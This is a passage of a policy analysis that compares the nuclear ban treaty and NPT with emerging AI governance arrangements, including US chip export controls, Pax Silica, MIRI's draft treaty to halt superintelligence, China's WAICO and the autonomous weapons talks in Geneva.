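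Onderco and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of the Dutch public for *When do the Dutch want to join the nuclear ban treaty?* (2021) and found general sympathy for the treaty. But most people wanted the Netherlands to join only together with its NATO allies or the nuclear-armed states. The Dutch government could easily accept that condition, since neither group is likely to join soon.

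These studies are weak evidence that the treaty has increased stigma. Japan's dislike of nuclear weapons dates from 1945, and none of the surveys measured opinion both before and after the treaty. All of them came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which has probably made Europeans more willing to rely on nuclear protection. But the Japanese result shows that a government can ignore a large majority on this subject for years, perhaps because few people base their vote on it.

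In Japan, the debate has moved in the other direction. Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, describes calls to revise the country's policy of keeping nuclear weapons off its territory, in anticipation of a new American cruise missile.

### Investors

Campaigners hoped that banks and pension funds would treat nuclear weapons like landmines and refuse to finance the companies that make them. The treaty does not mention finance, but an investor can still exclude a product that international law prohibits.

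The clearest example is ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees and one of the largest in Europe. In January 2018 it announced that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons and tobacco. One of its tests for excluding a product was whether a worldwide treaty aimed to eliminate it. ABP did this even though the Dutch government had voted against the ban treaty six months earlier.

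The wider figures are mixed. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, and ICAN track investment in 24 companies that work on nuclear weapons. The number of financial institutions with substantial holdings or loans fell from 287 in *Untenable Investments* (2024) to 260 in *At Great Cost* (2025), but the value of the shares and bonds they held rose from about $477 billion to about $514 billion. Higher share prices could account for the increase, since many of these companies also make conventional arms and have profited from the war in Ukraine. Still, a company has little reason to give up a government contract if new investors replace those it loses.

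European rules have also become less helpful to campaigners. In 2025 the European Commission moved to define the "prohibited weapons" that certain sustainable investments must avoid as those banned by treaties that most EU members have joined. The definition covers landmines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons. It leaves out nuclear weapons because Austria, Ireland and Malta are the only EU members that have joined the ban treaty. If enough EU members joined, the definition would cover nuclear weapons too.

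### How umbrella states have behaved

Umbrella states are a better test of stigma than nuclear-armed states because they have less to give up and most of them are democracies. An umbrella state can attend the treaty's meetings as an observer, which allows it to speak and submit papers but not vote.

Australia, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway observed the Vienna meeting in 2022, and all but the Netherlands observed the next one in 2023. Norway said that attending was not a step towards joining the treaty and that it fully supported NATO's nuclear deterrence. No NATO member attended in 2025.

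Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, told parliament that he had sent nobody in 2025 because threats had grown and NATO had to stay united, according to Teige. In October 2026 he still said it was valuable to be present where governments discuss disarmament. Five days before the review conference, he said the government had not decided whether to attend, and no Norwegian delegation was there when the conference opened. Norway's absence particularly disappointed campaigners because it had hosted the first humanitarian conference in 2013. Australia, by contrast, planned to send the deputy speaker of its lower house, according to a headline in Kawasaki's newsletter.

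The allies' military policies have moved further from the ban. Norwegian People's Aid found that many umbrella states have become more involved in nuclear exercises and support for nuclear forces since 2022. It lists seven states that host another country's nuclear weapons, including two added since the ban's adoption, Belarus and Britain. Public discussion of acquiring nuclear weapons also grew in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea in 2025 and early 2026.

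This is the strongest evidence against the claim that stigma is spreading among the states where it is most needed. Supporters could reply that the war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection caused the change, which is very likely true, and that attitudes might have hardened even more without the treaty. But if the treaty loses its influence whenever governments feel threatened, it will fail in the circumstances that make countries want nuclear weapons.

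### Signs of influence elsewhere

Supporters have better evidence from the UN and other international meetings. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group that includes the United States, China, Russia and India, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Campaigners thought this echoed the Vienna declaration of that June. Indonesia, which had signed the ban treaty and would later ratify it, chaired the G20 that year. But most G20 members had good reason to condemn Russian nuclear threats even without the treaty, and Russian officials continued to make menacing remarks.

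The treaty's members have also pushed for the humanitarian evidence to be studied outside their own meetings. At the 2015 NPT review conference, the five nuclear-weapon states dismissed this evidence as nothing new. Ireland and New Zealand, both parties to the ban treaty, later led a proposal for a UN scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. The General Assembly approved it in December 2024, although three of the five nuclear-weapon states, Britain, France and Russia, voted against it. IPPNW (2026), the international physicians' movement against nuclear war, calls the panel's work the first comprehensive UN study of its kind in nearly forty years. The World Health Organization is also updating its own assessment for the first time in over thirty years.

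ICAN claimed a more direct effect during the 2026 review conference. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans, and France had expanded its compensation for test victims that week. ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, argued that both governments knew the issue would be central to the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The timing gives her argument some support, but French Polynesians and British veterans had campaigned for decades, and the French compensation law dates from 2010. The conference may have influenced the timing of the two governments' decisions, but it is much less likely to be the reason for them.

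Even so, the treaty may be able to achieve more on compensation than on anything else. A government can help people harmed by its past tests without giving up any weapons, so it can agree to this far more easily than to disarmament.

### The strongest objections

The usual objection to the treaty is that it binds no state that has nuclear weapons, and its supporters concede this. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* says the treaty will not eliminate any weapons by itself but is likely to strengthen the legal and political norm against using them. In *One Year In*, Sanders-Zakre and Shelden (2026), both of ICAN, make a similar case and add that the treaty provides a framework for eliminating the weapons later.

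Supporters can also point out that France and China stayed outside the NPT until 1992, but those two countries could join it and keep their weapons. The ban requires nuclear-armed states to give up their weapons, so its members cannot expect them to join in the same way. The treaty's framework would be useful if a nuclear-armed state decided to disarm for its own reasons, as South Africa did, although members would first have to agree on who would carry out the inspections.

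A second complaint is that the pressure falls mainly on democracies. Campaigners can lobby parliaments in The Hague or Tokyo, but they cannot organise openly in Pyongyang and have little room to do so in Moscow or Beijing. The prohibition on assistance makes the imbalance worse, because the United States protects 32 of the 33 umbrella states and Russia protects only Belarus. If the treaty succeeded with umbrella states alone, it would weaken American alliances and leave Russia's and China's weapons untouched.

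The members answer that they criticise every nuclear-armed state. They condemned all nuclear threats in 2022, when the most recent ones were Russian, and Russia and China do care about their reputations in Africa and Asia, where the treaty has most support. The members are even-handed, but governments still differ in how they respond to public pressure. The danger is small in practice because the treaty has had so little effect on democracies. No umbrella state has joined it or given up nuclear protection because of it. Supporters can take little comfort from this, since they would be answering the objection by conceding that the treaty has not yet worked where it had the best chance.

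Opponents also fear that the ban competes with the NPT. A government might substitute the ban for the older treaty, or spend its limited diplomatic effort on meetings that the nuclear-armed states do not attend. For Norway, Eide prefers the NPT, the test ban treaty and work on verifying disarmament to the ban.

Little evidence since 2021 supports the fear that states would replace the NPT with the ban treaty. No party to the ban has left the NPT, and the ban caused little trouble at the NPT conferences of 2022 and 2026, which both failed because of wars.

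The two treaties may still compete for diplomats' attention. The ban's members can now hold a productive week of meetings in New York every year or two, with no nuclear-armed state there to veto their decisions, while a month of NPT talks is likely to end without an agreement. A small foreign ministry could reasonably send its best diplomats to the ban meetings instead. If many did so, the five nuclear-weapon states would face less pressure in the NPT, the one treaty that obliges them to negotiate on disarmament.

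## AI arrangements led by the great powers: what exists and what is proposed

No AI treaty divides states, as the NPT does, into those that may build the most capable systems and those that may not, and no international inspectors check what anyone is building. The great powers influence who gets advanced AI through looser means: American export controls, an American-led grouping called Pax Silica, and talks between the United States and China. Researchers have proposed much stricter arrangements, some modelled on nuclear treaties, but none has been adopted.

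### American export controls

Developers train an AI model by running enormous numbers of calculations, usually on thousands of specialised chips at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that very few companies can make these chips. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

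A government with power over these companies can decide who gets the chips. The United States has issued a series of export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them, covering dozens of countries. The controls also apply to knowledge, so an American company needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreigner.

The closest nuclear parallel to the US chip rules is the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), where buyers also have no vote. The NSG offered exceptions to win over Argentina and Brazil, but the United States can write its chip rules alone, so it does not have to offer exceptions to other exporters.

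It is unclear how well the controls work. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, describes growing concern in Washington about China's efforts to obtain Nvidia's best chips, and links to a November report that leading Chinese models were trained on chips China was not supposed to have. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* cites an Associated Press report that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers grow and weakened Nvidia's position in China. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, which therefore has a strong reason to call the controls futile. But both accounts could be true, since a country that cannot buy a technology may smuggle some of it and learn to make the rest. The United States put pressure on Brazil's nuclear suppliers in the 1970s, and Brazil now has its own centrifuges.

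### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026), it aims to bring friendly countries together to rival China in the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and electricity to chip factories and data centres.

Pax Silica's founding declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, refers to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security". Jacob Helberg, the under-secretary of state who leads the initiative, said more bluntly at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that winning the AI race included making American-led systems "the global default".

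Membership of Pax Silica depends on politics and can change quickly. The first meeting excluded India, and the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing (Asia Times). India joined two months later, during an AI summit in Delhi (ANI, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*). The Emirates signed the group's next declaration in November (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The NPT, by contrast, closed its list of nuclear-weapon states in 1967, and India has never been able to join that list.

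That next declaration was the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. Ten states signed it: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Maxwell reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would probably follow. The text identifies two groups of assets that the signatories want to protect, as set out in the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026):

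- Sensitive technologies, including software, materials, components and know-how, that could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage.
- Critical infrastructure, such as ports, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that manage them.

The signatories promised to enforce their national rules on these assets more strictly and to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers. They also proposed five working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security.

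These arrangements are still fairly undeveloped. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration does not specify how governments will carry it out. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. It also could not confirm that anyone had received money for a planned $50 million cargo verification system, which would start in Panama.

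The declaration does not name China, but China's foreign ministry took it as aimed at China and objected to "exclusive blocs". China has its own interest in objecting, since it hosts the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. There is also opposition in the Philippines, a partner country whose government has agreed to develop an industrial hub for Pax Silica about two hours from Manila, on a site the size of 3,000 football fields. Maxwell reports that more than 70 organisations have formed a network against the hub because they fear it will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

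Pax Silica resembles the NSG more than the NPT. Its members want to control who gets a technology, but they have not agreed to limit their own use of it or to admit inspectors. Its purpose, however, differs from the NSG's. A country that cannot buy an enrichment plant may still share the exporters' aim of having fewer states with the bomb. A country outside Pax Silica has a less obvious reason to want American systems to become the global default.

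### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi met in September and November 2026, with limited results on AI. Before the November meeting, which the two governments had planned to hold in Shenzhen, Maxwell listed the future of AI and trade in technology among the issues between them. The two countries have not agreed to any limit on how capable their AI systems may become.

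The San Francisco Declaration came out in the same week as the November meeting, so the United States was organising its partners to keep technology from China just before its president met China's leader. A later agreement is still possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT while competing in almost everything else. But those two governments both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, and the United States and China have not yet found a comparable aim for AI.

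### A draft treaty to halt the most advanced AI

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think it could wipe out humanity and nobody knows how to control it. The halt might last decades, but people could keep using existing AI systems, and developers could still build specialised ones for purposes such as medicine. The State Department, by contrast, describes Pax Silica as securing supply chains for an emerging "Super Intelligence" era.

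The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer must report the run beforehand and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars |

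The draft would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), which companies had already exceeded. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the front of the field in August 2025, took about three times as many. The draft sets a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Existing models could stay in use, but further training on any one of them could not exceed 10²³ operations.

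To enforce these limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. The draft forbids anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At a realistic pace, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Someone with an unmonitored set of that size could reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

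Governments would have 120 days to declare all larger sets of chips and move them to monitored sites. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would watch the sites with cameras and measure their power use. They might also require slow cables between the chips, which are fast enough for running a finished model but not for training a new one. According to the proposal, intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000, but finding fewer than 100 chips might be quite difficult.

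Limits on computing would not be enough by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or more efficient to train. This ban may be the hardest part to verify, since a few researchers working on ordinary computers would be hard to detect by satellite. The draft would rely on interviews, whistleblowers, and American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations.

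Members could sell AI chips to one another, with tracking, but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

The draft allows a member, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb data centres in any country, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The paper cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes helped to wreck the 2026 review conference less than a year later, and many governments would probably object just as strongly to an attack on a data centre, even if a treaty allowed it.

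### Why the authors start with two states

Scher and colleagues begin with the United States and China because most leading developers are there and neither country could achieve much by stopping alone. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the rest of the world would have to join eventually. They also want few governments in charge because the rules would need frequent changes.

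They expect other countries to join once their leaders understand the danger, and think the two powers' combined influence would bring in most of the reluctant ones. Members would gain security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions could persuade some of the rest. Another proposed incentive is that members could make and own chips "without a protective response from other states". This is partly a threat, since that response could be an attack.

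The NPT's history gives the paper some support, because nearly every state eventually joined. But some important states took more than twenty years to join, while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built bombs. The paper acknowledges such failures and argues that even one superintelligence would be too many. The agreement it proposes would therefore need fuller compliance than the NPT has ever had, and within a few years.

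They admit that the political will for this does not exist, and sketch a series of smaller steps as one possible way forward. The first is a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals, banks or elections.

### The draft compared with the NPT

The authors modelled their preamble on the NPT's, but the two texts distribute power and duties differently:

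| | NPT | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment, but a majority of all parties must also approve it | An executive council of the United States and China, which can amend the agreement without a vote by other members |
| Who is inspected | States without nuclear weapons; the five accept only what they choose | All members, including the United States and China |
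| Who keeps an advantage | The five keep their weapons | Nobody may train more powerful models, but the leaders keep their existing models, data centres and chip industries |
| What the others receive | Access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks | A halt by the leaders from the start, and access to chips under monitoring |

On paper, a halt that also binds the leading AI countries is less unequal than the NPT, under which the five nuclear-weapon states promised only to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline. Under the draft, the United States and China would stop training larger models when everyone else did. An American company would need a Chinese inspector's signature for a medium-sized training run, a kind of control the NPT never gave other countries over an American weapons laboratory.

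The draft is much more unequal in who makes the rules. The council works by consensus, so each of its two members has a veto, and each can also overrule the technical body that runs the inspections. Other governments may recommend amendments, but the council "is not obligated to adopt them". The council is meant to emulate the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that Board has 35 members and can decide by vote. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would follow the rules without being a member, much as it does with the NPT.

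The draft would let the council tighten the rules for all members, which would remove the easiest form of resistance that the NPT left open. Brazil and Egypt could refuse the Additional Protocol for decades because new inspection duties needed each state's consent. Under the draft, a government that disliked a change could only comply or leave. To leave, it would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other states could still attack it if they believed it was working on superintelligence.

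Inspections are also not fully equal. A member that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection, but the council must approve it by consensus. As the text stands, the United States and China are therefore the only members that could veto an inspection of their own territory. The draft also permits lighter monitoring of sensitive places such as military data centres. The paper acknowledges that this could damage the agreement if members see it as unfair. It does not say that the council must stay at two members, and it predicts that other powerful states will bargain for seats. Adding France or India would make the council more representative, but most members would still have no vote.

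### Chips for Peace and the warning about clubs

Other proposals would let the leading states keep developing advanced AI but ask them to share what they gain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes one of these, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024). Participating states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits broadly, and together restrict supplies of chips and other essential inputs to states that stayed out. O'Keefe based the proposal on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology.

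Chips for Peace is closer to the original nuclear bargain than the MIRI draft is. The leading countries would keep developing a technology that others could not easily match, and would share some of the benefits with them. Washington would find this easier to accept than a halt, and a poorer country might prefer useful technology now to protection from a danger it doubts. But the NPT made a similar promise about peaceful technology, and the exporters later decided among themselves what to sell. A promise to share AI's benefits would be just as easy to put off if it didn't specify amounts and dates. The MIRI draft has an advantage here because its main offer to other countries is a halt by the leaders, which would begin with the agreement.

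O'Keefe's proposal is one of the 43 works Hatz reviews, all of which draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison say that AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear weapons, that software is harder to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that many researchers use the comparison in ways that do not require the two technologies to be closely similar. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry over AI. Others study policies that failed, or cite the radical plans of the 1940s to show that governments have considered ambitious controls before. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear and other precedents for nearly every article of their draft as evidence that such rules are politically possible, not that they would work for AI.

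One failure in the review is the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. By their reasoning, an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to that country's rivals.

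Hatz also warns that controls run by a "club" of technologically advanced states could widen the gap between them and everyone else, a complaint that critics have long made about the nuclear regime. The warning applies to Chips for Peace, and to Pax Silica if it develops into a real system of controls. It also applies to the MIRI draft, although that club has only two members. The draft gives China the same veto as the United States, which meets the objection that Moscow raised in 1946. Brazil or India could still raise it, because their companies would need American and Chinese permission for any sizeable training run, under rules that Washington and Beijing could rewrite without them.

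## Could excluded states write rival AI rules?

Many governments with no say in American or Chinese decisions on AI have started to organise. Most of them want more access to the technology, which only the countries and companies that have it can provide. States without nuclear weapons were in an easier position, because they could ban the bomb among themselves without anyone else's consent. Many states do want to prohibit autonomous weapons, so the talks on those weapons are the best guide to whether AI could have a treaty like the nuclear ban.

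### WAICO's members and powers

The largest new body is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, as recorded in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members, the business news outlet Yicai reported. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows technical standards in China, names 37 of them:

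| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
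| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No member of the European Union has joined WAICO, nor have any of the ten states that signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration in November. India, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Nigeria and Mexico have not joined either, so WAICO can hardly speak for the developing world as a whole. Southeast Asia is divided. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members have joined WAICO, while Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration and the Philippines is to host a Pax Silica industrial hub.

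SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half the world's population. Their national populations add up to about 40%, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that total.

Any state may join WAICO. Its Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. According to SESEC, WAICO will focus on training and access to AI, matching countries that need AI services with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. Neither SESEC nor the ministry mentions any duty to limit AI or admit inspectors.

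WAICO could still make rules by setting technical standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. If WAICO adopted a common safety test for medical chatbots, and its members' hospitals bought only systems that passed, foreign companies would have a commercial reason to meet the test, whether or not their own governments had joined. If Chinese engineers had written most of the test, Chinese systems would probably pass most easily. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be genuinely pluralistic or will spread Chinese-led standards.

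The organisation is still being set up. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported, making China the first country to ratify it.

### The United Nations and the regional bodies

Every state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, and the United States and China have competed for support there. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe AI and development, and in July it adopted a Chinese-led one on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Cai and Guan, 2026, *The Differentiated Global South*, Fudan University). The panel assesses evidence, and the dialogue lets governments discuss policy. Neither can make binding rules, and their mandate excludes military uses.

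At the July 2026 dialogue, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. China presented its cheap, open models as a public good that could narrow global inequality, according to a Reuters report cited in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). A government that mainly wants affordable AI would find China's offer more attractive. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

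António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said at WAICO's launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). WAICO could help the UN's efforts by training officials to take part in them, but it could also draw governments away into a smaller forum with one dominant member.

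Other groupings have issued principles more than rules:

- The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called in July 2025 for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance.
- India hosted the 2026 AI summit in Delhi, the first in the series to take place in a developing country. The resulting declaration was voluntary.
- The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024 that stresses investment, skills and African data. Cai and Guan connect the Union's work on AI to Agenda 2063, its long-term development plan.
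- ASEAN published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024, which companies are free to ignore.
- Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, to which China, Russia and India belong, have promised to coordinate "governance rules, and technical standards" while respecting sovereignty, as quoted in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

Cai and Guan doubt that these efforts will merge into a "third pole" beside the United States and China. They sort developing countries into four types. Most African Union members put development first, while the ASEAN states balance outside rules against one another. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have enough capacity to seek their own rules, and small island states depend heavily on templates from international bodies. Cai and Guan expect loose cooperation on particular subjects,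 such as affordable computing or data in local languages.

That forecast is plausible, and notable because it came from a Shanghai institute at the conference where China launched WAICO. But the Non-Aligned Movement was just as varied. Its members included India, which built the bomb, and Pacific and African states that never considered it, yet they took common positions on nuclear weapons for decades. Differences in capacity matter more for AI because states that want the same chips may compete for them.

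### Why WAICO is not another ban treaty

In 2014, the American political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane wrote about "contested multilateralism", in which dissatisfied states use one international institution to challenge another. These states can move an issue to an existing body whose rules or membership suit them better (regime shifting) or set up a new body (competitive regime creation). Morse and Keohane expect such challenges when the states that benefit from the old institution refuse to reform it and the challengers have a credible alternative.

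Supporters of the nuclear ban moved the issue from consensus bodies to the General Assembly, whose vote then let them create a new treaty. Both steps took decision-making away from the nuclear-armed states.

WAICO is a new body, but what it contests is less clear. SESEC calls it a counterpart to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, whose members are mostly rich countries and which is linked to their economic forum, the OECD. That partnership isn't binding either. AI has no equivalent of the NPT, so excluded states do not yet have an unequal treaty to overturn. They object mainly to export controls and the concentration of companies and chips, which a new treaty alone would not change.

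WAICO also differs from the ban treaty in who leads it. No nuclear-armed state helped write the ban, but WAICO's founders include China, Russia and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons. More importantly, China is one of the two leading AI developers, and an organisation headquartered in Shanghai is unlikely to adopt rules that restrict Chinese laboratories.

The closest nuclear precedent is Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Like the United States in the 1950s, China is offering a technology it already has and hopes to gain influence in return. A country that cannot get American chips may still benefit from accepting. Kenya could use WAICO to train engineers without accepting China's views on anything else. Several members, including Brazil and Indonesia, also deal extensively with American companies.

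### Autonomous weapons, the closest parallel

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

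The dispute follows the nuclear pattern closely. At the convention's 2021 review conference, the parties agreed only to "intensify" their efforts, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called a missed opportunity. Thirty-two Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty in February 2023, as the ICRC noted that year. That October, Guterres and the ICRC's president asked governments to finish one by 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

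Supporters then turned to the General Assembly. In 2023, Austria and 43 other states proposed a resolution on autonomous weapons, and 164 states supported it, according to the ICRC (2024). That majority was larger than any the nuclear ban received, but the text was much weaker. It did not open treaty negotiations, and the United States voted for it. Russia and India voted against it. India has complained about the NPT's unequal rules for more than fifty years, but it is also a large military power.

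In August 2026 Guterres and the ICRC repeated their appeal and said the November review conference "offers the clearest path available" to binding rules, as quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. At that conference, seven states led the campaign for a binding protocol: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Several had also led the nuclear ban. But Belgium is a NATO member that hosts American nuclear bombs, and the nuclear ban never won the support of such a state.

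The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The parties negotiated into the early hours of 21 November and reached an agreement that *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes as minimal. A group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

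Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the agreement a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty (Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakening of the agreement to American and Russian opposition. The Swiss and ICRC reactions are both fair, because the experts now have a text to write, but the United States and Russia can still block it in 2028.

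Accepting the mandate may also have delayed a move to another forum. After the 2015 NPT review conference failed, supporters of a nuclear ban were free to ask the General Assembly for a working group that could vote. In 2026, by contrast, the weapons convention's parties agreed on a process that works by consensus. Anyone who now proposes a treaty in New York will be told that the Geneva talks need time to finish, probably until the end of 2028.

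The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, about half the UN's membership. In December 2016, 113 states voted to negotiate the nuclear ban. If most of the 98 voted for negotiations, they could probably win a mandate in the General Assembly, because many other states would abstain or not vote. But some of them are only "open to" a treaty, and a government may say this because nobody is yet asking it to choose between a treaty and good relations with the United States or Russia.

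Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have a better reason to wait for the military powers than supporters of the nuclear ban had. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a ban among the rest at least confirmed that they would not acquire them. Autonomous drones are cheap, and many smaller armies are buying or building them. A treaty without the main producers would restrict its members while their possible opponents kept buying.

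### What the nuclear treaties had in their favour

The nuclear-weapon-free zones and the ban treaty depended on four conditions. The states involved had a common interest in abstaining from nuclear weapons, gave up little by doing so, had a forum where no opponent could veto the result, and had help from organised campaigners. Autonomous weapons partly meet these conditions, and general-purpose AI meets only one of them well.

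| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared interest in abstaining | Strong: most members never wanted the bomb | Mixed: many fear the weapons, some also want them | Weak: most governments want more AI |
| Low cost of abstaining | Yes: members had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT | Rising, as cheap drones spread | No: a country would lose economic and medical uses |
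| A forum without a veto | Each region for the zones, and the General Assembly for the ban | The General Assembly, though not yet for negotiating a treaty | The General Assembly, which has created a panel and a dialogue |
| Organised campaigners | ICAN, the Red Cross, doctors and test survivors | Stop Killer Robots and the Red Cross | Divided between those who want to slow AI down and those who want to spread it |

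The first condition is the most important. Cai and Guan argue that fair AI governance depends less on "seats at the table" than on whether developing countries can evaluate models, build datasets and get computing power. They count about 260 data centres in Africa, less than 6% of the American total. A government in that position could not carry out a large training run, but it still has little reason to sign a treaty giving them up.

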